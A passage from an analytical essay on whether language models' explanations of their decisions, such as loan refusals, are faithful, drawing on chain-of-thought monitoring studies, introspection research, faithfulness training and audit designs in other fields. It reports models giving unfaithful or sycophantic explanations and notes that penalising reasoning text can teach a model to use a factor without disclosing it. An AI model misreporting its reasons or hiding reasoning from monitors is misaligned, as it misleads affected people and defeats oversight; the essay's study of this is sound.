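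METR's standard was looser than the one in most cue tests. A model that worked through the clue's arithmetic passed even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the same models were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues. METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the chains of thought and judge whether a clue had produced the answer. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't.

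These results are good evidence that chains of thought can help people monitor complicated behaviour. They are less reassuring about refusal letters, because a model may need no written reasoning to use an applicant's occupation, just as METR's models needed none to use a simple clue. A monitor can also succeed by noticing that something is wrong, but an applicant needs the actual reason.

### What models can report about themselves

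Self-explanations had a small advantage in the tests by Mayne and colleagues, which raises the question of whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer could not get from their behaviour. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. In one experiment it describes, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on data about the first. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did. In another experiment, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. Each model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

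A model can appear to have self-knowledge when it is only using evidence available to anyone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Later work found that the model had relied on surface features of the sentence, which any reader could use.

More direct experiments alter a model's internal activity and test whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can describe their internal states accurately, but not consistently. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found no sign of privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other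 model predicted its own.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that even privileged access would not prove introspection, because everything a model does involves its internal states. Whether a model introspects matters for theories of mind but much less for a borrower, who needs the stated reason to be correct however the model arrived at it.

### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues think self-explanations are "questionably faithful", but they also doubt that current tests can determine whether an explanation is faithful. Many of these tests change part of the input and compare the answers. A language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, so a difference between answers may be due to chance. Even a missing comma can change the answer, so an edit may have an effect unrelated to the explanation. Asking for an explanation can also affect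 the decision.

Deleting the words that an explanation identifies as important is an unreliable test for another reason. A model may fall back on general knowledge and, for example, still judge a review to be positive after a tester has removed every word expressing an opinion. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean the explanation was unfaithful. But unnatural text can also make a model do things it otherwise would not, such as refuse to answer.

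These objections apply most strongly to tests that make one edit and collect one answer. Karvonen and colleagues measured rates over 30 answers, then had a separate agent repeat the edits in its own wording, which reproduced about 90% of the results. Mayne and colleagues used real records to avoid unnatural text, and estimated how much randomness limits prediction. For Qwen3-32B, even someone who knew its most likely answer to every question could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The gain from its explanations was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

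Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. A doctor, for instance, could treat a model's account as an argument for or against a diagnosis and check it against the evidence. This use is sensible when the person still has the decision to make and can see the evidence. A refused borrower is in a weaker position, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

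## Whether required self-explanations would become empty too

Today little depends on most self-explanations. A bank employee asks a model why it wrote "refuse", reads the answer and moves on. If the law required the model's explanation with every refusal, the bank would need that explanation to satisfy other people, and their reactions could change what the model writes.

The argument that required self-explanations would gradually become empty has three premises. First, a legal duty to provide explanations means that somebody has to approve them. Second, approval depends mainly on plausibility, because approvers usually see only the text. Third, developers and deployers then choose, and train for, whatever gets approved. If all three are right, explanations will become more convincing without becoming more faithful.

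### Who would approve the explanations

Approval has to mean something looser for a bank's refusal letters, because no official approves each one before the bank sends it. The bank's compliance staff would approve the system that writes the letters, probably after reading a sample. An examiner might later read a few more. An applicant who doesn't complain also gives a kind of approval, and a bank can count complaints much more easily than false reasons.

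Of these people, only the staff and the examiner could ask for the decision record, and they might not. New York City's enforcement department missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's office found in the same companies' hiring audits.

The premise is weakest where nobody reads the explanations, because they would drift towards persuasive text only if a reader's reaction mattered to the bank. A bank that expects no examiner and few complaints has no reason to make its explanations persuasive, so they would probably stay as good or as bad as the model happened to make them.

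### Reasons with nothing in them

The best-known evidence that people respond to the mere form of a reason is a photocopier experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Experimenters at a New York university approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. They either gave no reason, said they were in a rush, or said "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

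| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree out of habit when they hear a reason, unless the favour is large enough to make them think.

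Groups of 15 to 25 people are weak evidence for this conclusion. The statistician Andrew Gelman re-examined the figures in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason and 50% when given the empty one. The difference of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily have produced it. Folkes repeated parts of the experiment with different wording, and the abstract of *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports that the original results did not reappear. People agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason.

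Even on the original figures, a loan applicant is closer to the people asked for a large favour, because a refusal matters to her and she will read the reason, while an employee who approves hundreds of letters a day is closer to those asked for a small one.

Researchers have also tested empty explanations in software. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had 30 people use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw empty or "placebic" ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Trust was similar in the two groups that saw explanations and generally lower in the group that saw none. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four of the ten people with empty explanations chose it, as did four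 of the ten with real ones and nobody in the group without explanations.

The groups were tiny, and the supposedly empty explanations had some content. One promised that the recommendation would give "the best result", which is a reason to choose the salad whether or not it is true. The finding may therefore be about unsupported promises, which a language model can also write.

Other results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises earlier studies, including one in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In two others, empty explanations improved people's opinion of a decision only when the decision seemed to come from a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations. In *How model accuracy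 and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised reported trust. They lowered it for the most accurate system and did not make people trust a system that was nearly always wrong.

People in those last two experiments could partly judge the answers themselves, because they had their own opinions of the songs or their own labels for the items. But an applicant has no independent view of what a scoring model did with her file.

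### Explanations that come with advice

Language models seldom write explanations as bare as "because I have to make copies", so experiments with AI advice are a better guide. Researchers give people a task and an AI's answer, show some people an explanation as well, and measure how often people follow correct and incorrect answers. A useful explanation should make people follow correct answers more often and incorrect ones less often.

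Explanations often make people rely more on an AI whether it is right or wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose by at least as much as reliance on right ones. When the explanations were persuasive, fewer people did better than the AI alone. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference too small to be meaningful. They gained from the explanations because the AI's advice was worth following, and they became no better at spotting its errors.

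The strongest result on the other side comes from questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of help:

| Help given | Overall accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
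| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Here the model's explanations improved both kinds of judgment and helped more than the experts' explanations. This is probably because LSAT questions contain everything a reader needs to check an argument. Even so, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

All these experiments measure whether people notice a wrong answer. Someone who approves refusal letters has the harder job of noticing a false reason, which can accompany a sound decision. If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of a fraud flag and the letter cites her short credit history, knowing that the refusal was right doesn't help the reviewer notice that the stated reason is false.

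People learn whom to believe if they find out who was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants adjusted their reliance on a model's advice when the experimenters revealed the correct answers. But a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded participants who were unsure of their own answer 61% of the time. In final trials without feedback, models changed the minds of unsure participants 89% of the time. Applicants get no such feedback, and neither does a compliance officer, unless someone compares a sample of letters with the decisions behind them.

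Some designs help readers to be more critical. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes research in which showing sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers, and other research in which questions that prompted people to reason helped them recognise flawed claims. In a refusal letter, the nearest thing to a source is the income figure the bank used.

### Accepting a ruling

A bank that writes explanations also cares whether the applicant disputes the decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) describes a test of a similar situation by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine losing a court case decided with AI assistance. One group learnt how the AI worked in general, another learnt how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.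 All participants answered on seven-point scales.

Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with the general description and 4.33 with the account of the recommendation.

The general description of the system lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and the specific explanation lowered it by 0.93. The general description therefore had about 86% of the specific explanation's effect, although it gave the loser nothing to use in an appeal. A deployer that judged its explanations by how many people appealed would see little benefit in giving specific reasons.

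The researchers found that explanations made people feel respected, and that this accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Feeling respected is a real benefit, and people who understand a correct ruling may avoid a hopeless appeal, but appeals also catch mistakes. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two benefits of letting litigants contest rulings, correcting errors and respecting their dignity. An explanation that serves dignity could discourage appeals and so reduce the number of errors that courts correct.

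Participants only said what they would do in imagined cases, and those given explanations still leaned slightly towards appealing. The press release also doesn't mention whether participants could tell a right ruling from a wrong one. To find out whether explanations discourage justified appeals, researchers would have to vary the quality of the ruling and see whether people with a good case still contested it.

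### Approving by habit

Software developers already approve text from language models throughout the day. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, often have to ask permission before acting. These requests differ from explanations of past decisions, but the developer is in much the same position as a loan officer who has to sign off on each loan refusal a model makes.

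Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

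Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. The decline over the session is harder to dismiss, because their files weren't at risk at the start either.

Developers' own accounts suggest the same habit. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people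 had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. In another survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed that they read permission requests carefully.

Part of the trouble is that approval requests give users little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a short script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

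Users review more critically when there is more to judge. They reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes, but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe work that users care about, and users can compare them with what they asked for. Similarly, the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny if they usually inspected the exact changes to the code. People can evidently review a model's text critically, but a loan officer who had to review fifty refusals an hour would be likely to do so only cursorily.

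### What approval rewards

How strongly approval favours true explanations depends on how well the approver can recognise them. Say a share t of a vendor's letters give the true reason, and an approver passes a fraction a of the true letters and f of the false ones. The vendor's overall approval rate is

f + t × (a − f).

If the pass rates for true letters (a) and false letters (f) are nearly equal, making more letters true hardly changes the overall pass rate. Suppose 60% of the letters are true. An approver who reads only the text passes 95% of the true letters and 90% of the false ones. Another approver, who also has the decision record, passes 95% of the true letters and 30% of the false ones. The vendor can either work on truthfulness or polish the writing, and polishing makes every letter 3 percentage points more likely to pass.

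| The vendor's letters | Approved on the text alone | Approved with the decision record |
|---|---|---|
| 60% true | 93% | 69% |
| 60% true, better written | 96% | 72% |
| 90% true | 94.5% | 88.5% |

An approver with only the text rewards polished writing more than a large improvement in truthfulness, while one with the decision record rewards truthfulness far more. The numbers are invented, but the experiments on advice suggest that people who see only text are often closer to the text-only approver.

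A vendor could respond to this incentive without training anything, by trying several models or sets of instructions and keeping the one whose letters the bank's staff like best. Some of this selection has already happened, because developers train general-purpose models to give coherent and helpful answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users, so a reader may get an explanation that fits what she already believed. They also cite work on "adversarial helpfulness", in which a model's explanation makes a wrong answer look right.

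### Training models to explain themselves truthfully

Developers could instead reward faithfulness itself. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small open models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward.

Their method builds on the planted-cue test. In one example, the researchers ask the model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. They then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the word. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out. The model earns a reward of 1 when its explanation gets this right and 0 otherwise. Always mentioning the word, or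 never mentioning it, would earn the reward only half the time, because the inserted words changed the answer in half of the examples.

Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether something influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. For inserted words, training raised this score from near zero to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. If the errors were evenly balanced, explanations would be right about the inserted word roughly 77% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

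Scores were higher, up to 0.664, for hints such as a teacher's opinion of the answer. But the paper gives an identical pair of scores for another training method, which taught models only to detect a hint's influence and left them poor at disclosing it. One pair may be a copying error, so the results for inserted words are safer to rely on.

The gains may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers labelled which insertions mattered before training and didn't update the labels as the model changed. A model could therefore improve its score by explaining its decisions better or by changing them to fit the old labels. Training also made the explanations shorter.

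What the models learnt carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words scored only 0.178 on hints about someone's opinion, and Qwen showed no such transfer. A vendor that trained a model to pass a known test could end up like the nursing homes that wheeled sleeping residents into the activity room. The model would report the planted influences and still omit an applicant's occupation.

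Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general aim, self-consistency, which means judging a model's answers in relation to one another. For explanations, the training would compare what a model says about its behaviour with how it behaves across many cases. A consistency score φ is 0 if the two agree and −1 if they conflict, and the training maximises

ordinary performance + λ × average φ,

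where λ sets how much consistency counts. The performance term is necessary because consistency alone is easy to achieve. A model that refused every applicant and wrote "I refuse everyone" would be perfectly consistent.

If a model uses occupation but denies doing so, a developer can resolve the conflict by training the model either to correct its explanation or to stop using occupation. An applicant might well prefer the second. Pres and colleagues argue for a research programme but don't measure how much it would help, and they cite one experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users.

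Much less is certain about what happens when the reward depends on the reasoning text itself. Training generally strengthens whatever the grader sees and rewards. If a grader marks down any chain of thought that mentions occupation, a model can avoid the penalty by ignoring occupation or by using it without saying so, and the text looks the same in both cases. Cheah and colleagues suspect that rewarding explanations for persuading an outside judge may discourage models from disclosing their biases, but they did not test this.

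So training could make explanations more truthful or less. Rewarding truthfulness takes more work, because the developer has to alter inputs, rerun the model and compare the answers, while rewarding plausibility only requires a person or another model to read the text. This difference in effort does not show that vendors are training for plausibility to satisfy regulators.

### How AI explanations differ from older disclosures

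Some of the old reasons for empty disclosures no longer apply. An employee once had to spend time looking up the income figure behind a refusal, but a model that has the file can quote it at almost no cost. An informative letter therefore costs the bank less to produce, though the disputes that a candid letter invites cost as much as before. This helps a bank that intends to be honest, even if no one inspects it, but a bank that wants fewer disputes can produce a page of agreeable prose just as easily.

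Unlike a template, a model can also tailor an explanation to the case and the reader, writing in an applicant's own language and avoiding terms such as "debt-to-income ratio". If the reason is true, simpler wording helps her whether or not an auditor sees it. But tailoring can't make a reason true. Letters that differ from one applicant to the next can still be as uninformative as the random ones in the example of a thousand refusals, and they would be more convincing than a form. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a model asked to put a calculated reason into plain language may omit or invent causes, and they want the result verified before anyone relies on it.

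An applicant could also ask questions, which a printed form doesn't allow. Asking questions helped the patients who consulted GPT-3 about a heart procedure. The woman with the lodger could ask what income the bank had used, and would notice if the lodger's rent was missing. This works for facts she already knows, but if she asked whether her occupation had counted against her, she couldn't tell whether the answer was true, and a fluent denial might persuade her to drop the matter.

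The largest advantage is that an auditor can rerun the system. If the bank has kept the same version of the language model and its instructions, an auditor can test what the model would have decided if the applicant had earned $400 more. Nobody can run that counterfactual test on a loan officer's decision from last March, because his state of mind can't be recreated. The test helps only if someone runs it, and the applicant can't do that from a letter.

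Most people recognise a 20-page consent form or a ticked box as boilerplate and expect little from it. They get no such warning from a fluent but false explanation of a loan decision that mentions the applicant's job, her salary and the amount she asked to borrow. An auditor who spends a minute on each explanation may also rate the false one above a true but clumsy one.

Using one model at scale also spreads its mistakes. If a model writes letters for many lenders and gives a false reason in 2% of them, 100,000 of every five million recipients get a false reason. Those who apply to another lender may get the same false reason and take it as confirmation. Human loan officers' mistakes would vary more from one bank to the next.

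A shared flaw is also easier to find and mend. If 2% of letters are false and an auditor can recognise a false one, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 200 is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

That 98% chance is practically the same whether the model has written fifty thousand letters or five million, and one correction to the model can fix all later letters. An auditor looking for the bad habits of 500 loan officers would need a sample from each of them. But the 98% assumes that the auditor recognises every false reason. An auditor who recognised only one false letter in ten would have about a 33% chance of finding any, and would need a sample of nearly 2,000 to reach 98%.

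## Audit designs that have kept disclosures informative

An auditor who recognises a false report may still pass it, because auditors usually work for the organisation they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. They changed how one such market worked, in the Indian state of Gujarat, and measured the effect on the auditors' reports and on pollution.

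### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Under the original scheme, a plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court that created the scheme barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and ruled that a firm could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

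Audit prices suggested that many auditors were skipping the measurements. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average (about $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners cited its inaction in a failed lawsuit to abolish the audits.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of them, 233 plants, to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

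| Change | How it worked | Weakness in the old system |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers drew an auditor for each plant by lot | Plants could shop for a lenient auditor |
| Central payment | A common fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit | Fees could depend on the findings and did not cover the sampling |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced | Almost nobody checked the auditors' work |
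| Incentive pay, in the second year | 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter, 35,000 for the least accurate | Accuracy earned nothing extra |

A back-check is a second, independent measurement of a sample of cases that an auditor has already reported on. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew that back-checks would happen but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

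To set the bonuses, the researchers compared the two readings for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings.

Each auditor's score was the average of two figures, the average error for water and the average error for air, so an auditor whose readings all matched scored zero. An auditor who reported one pollutant too low and another too high could also score near zero, though few plants would want a reading that was too high.

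### Effects on the reports and on pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were.

The false readings clustered just below the limit. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a reading just under the limit attracts less attention than one far below it. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' readings fell in this range, compared with 14% of the back-checks, so some auditors were evidently still misreporting their results.

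Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of this reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping those readings shrinks the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers believe the readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

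The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many remained over the limit. This fits the way the regulator punished plants, since those only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

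The reform also did not significantly change the share of plants that failed to submit an audit report, which was about three in ten in a given year.

### Why the trial cannot separate the four changes

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. With higher pay but no back-checks, an auditor could pocket the extra money or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would keep winning contracts despite the back-checks. And an auditor assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford to take the samples.

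The bonuses probably made auditors more accurate. During the first year, reported pollution fell at plants under the new rules as their emissions fell. When the bonuses began at the start of the second year, reported pollution at those plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while it stayed flat at plants under the old rules. Another change at those plants at the same time could also have caused the jump. Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks alone helped. Under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after the colleges had back-checked one of their other plants.

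A government that copies only part of the package therefore can't know whether it will work. Gujarat kept most of it. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which all four economists belong, reports that since 2015 the state's software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed price for audits. J-PAL's announcement *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

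India's 2025 national audit rules are vaguer. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* says that a randomised process will assign projects to auditors. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire their own auditors to check compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. It adds that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be few officials to act on a truthful report.

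Duflo and colleagues estimate that the full package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, against benefits of about $7,300 from lower pollution. They describe both figures as tentative.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Unlike the Gujarat reports, which only the regulator needed to understand, restaurant hygiene grades are meant for anyone walking past. Los Angeles County introduced them in January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. County inspectors score each restaurant out of 100, and a card in the window shows the result as an A, B or C.

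Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that posting hygiene grade cards in restaurant windows raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. This fall was the strongest evidence that hygiene had improved, because scores could have risen if inspectors became more lenient once restaurants had to display bad grades.

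Restaurant hygiene grading became the standard example of a disclosure that works, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated it as an exception to their argument. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted it. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

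Ho and colleagues then extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had peaked in the south of the state in 1994, just before the original data began. Illness was already falling across the region when Los Angeles introduced its cards. A follow-up, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019), applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading rules. The method produced an apparent fall in illness of about 27% there, the same as in the parts of Los Angeles where display was compulsory.

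Jin and Leslie (2019) replied to their critics in a paper with the same title as the critique, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They maintained that illness had fallen relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that illness fell everywhere at once, not first in Los Angeles. Their explanation is more convincing. They trace much of the outbreak to a single egg ranch, and the reforms that followed changed how the state's egg producers worked.

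Without the illness result, nobody can tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue finding. If that finding holds, customers trusted the posted letter grade whether or not it was accurate.

### Inflated and inconsistent grades

An earlier study, Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), gives reason to doubt the letter grades. It analysed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten other jurisdictions. In San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947, eight of the 8,941 graded restaurants had a B, none had a C, and the rest had an A. By the measure used earlier for refusal letters, a San Diego grade can remove at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about a restaurant's hygiene, whereas three equally common grades could remove up to 1.58 bits.

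San Diego's restaurant inspection scores suggest that inspectors were helping restaurants get an A, though the restaurants may really have been clean. An A required at least 90, and 703 restaurants scored exactly 90, while only two scored 89. One inspector, asked about scores of 89, said "I usually warn somebody at that point." Restaurants that scored below 90 could pay $142 an hour for another inspection, and nearly a quarter of them got an A within a day. Louisville, Kentucky, lowered its cutoff for an A from 93 to 90 and then to 85.

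New York City's grades varied widely, unlike San Diego's, but a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about its cleanliness later. Ho blames complicated criteria that inspectors found hard to apply consistently. San Diego's grades therefore resemble the identical refusal letters, and New York's are closer to the random ones. New York's system also moved inspectors away from the riskiest restaurants, because they had to spend time settling the grades of safer ones.

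Later evidence from New York is more favourable. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study by Firestone and Hedberg that compared the five years after grading began with the five years before. Salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year in the city relative to the rest of the state. However, a similar before-and-after comparison misled people about Los Angeles. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* found that New York's grades improved inspection scores and reduced fines but had little clear effect on sales. The better scores could again reflect either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors.

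Independence was not enough to keep San Diego's restaurant grades accurate. Restaurants do not choose their inspectors, but the inspectors had to give owners bad news in person and had a good deal of discretion over each point. Having a second inspector recheck the scores would have shown how often inspectors raised an 89 to a 90.

### Counting missing trial results

Medical researchers can mislead doctors by leaving results out, even though everything they publish may be true. For example, a company might run two trials of a drug and publish only the favourable one. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors of many trials to post summary results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* explains that a 2016 rule let the FDA fine sponsors who fail to report.

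Outsiders can audit compliance with this duty without permission, because the registry shows the completion date and whether the results have been posted. New York's hiring law provides no comparable list of employers required to produce a report.

In *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015), Goldacre called for audits and individual accountability. His group at Oxford later set up a public website that names sponsors with overdue results. In a 2020 article in *The Lancet*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported that of the 4,209 trials due to report results by then, 41% had posted them on time and 64% had posted them at all. Punctuality had not improved since July 2018, a few months after the site opened, and the government had not yet fined anyone. Publicity alone evidently did little to improve compliance, although there was no untracked group to show whether compliance would otherwise have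 got worse.

Legal pressure was weaker still for British universities. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 overdue trials without summary results in October 2020. American law seemed to cover only four of them, and no British or European law required the others to post summaries on that registry. A public count of missing results depends on an accurate record of which trials must report them. The true number under American law was probably higher than four, because the tracking data did not yet reflect a February 2020 court ruling that extended the duty to older trials.

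A tracker that counts only results posted on a registry can make secrecy look worse than it is. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on the registry for 46% of 1,091 trials, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years, mostly in journals. Counting posted results also doesn't show whether they are complete or honest. Only 64% of the California trials were registered before they began, so for the rest, readers cannot be sure that the researchers chose what to measure before they saw the data.

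### Testing medicine leaflets and labels on readers

None of these audits measures whether anyone understands the disclosure. The European Union has required drug companies to test this for the leaflets in medicine packets since the mid-2000s. A company normally shows the draft to about 20 people in two rounds and asks each of them around 15 questions, such as what to do after missing a dose. Participants have to find the answer in the leaflet and explain it in their own words, much as patients do in teach-back.

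The European Commission's 2009 guideline on readability sets a pass mark for each question. 90% of readers should find the information, and 90% of those should understand it. This means 81% of all readers (0.9 × 0.9), or about 16 out of 20, should both find and understand it.

The 16 readers who answer correctly need not be the same for each question. Four wrong answers on each of 15 questions makes 60, so a leaflet could pass even if each of the 20 readers got three questions wrong. With a sample this small, a question can also pass by chance. If only 70% of the public could answer it, at least 16 of 20 readers would still get it right about 24% of the time. A company that ran the test twice would have a 42% chance of passing that question at least once.

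The company also commissions the test and drafts the questions, and it can sometimes avoid a new test by citing one on a similar leaflet. But the regulator sees the results before it approves the medicine, so a company cannot simply ignore a bad result. The test probably weeds out the worst leaflets, but in 2017 the Commission still reported that the language in leaflets was often too complex and the layout not always easy to use.

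American companies that want to sell a medicine without a prescription have to convince the FDA that people can use it without a doctor's help. The agency's 2010 guidance on label comprehension studies advises them to include people with limited literacy and to set a target comprehension rate for each message before the study begins. The target should be higher where a misunderstanding would be dangerous.

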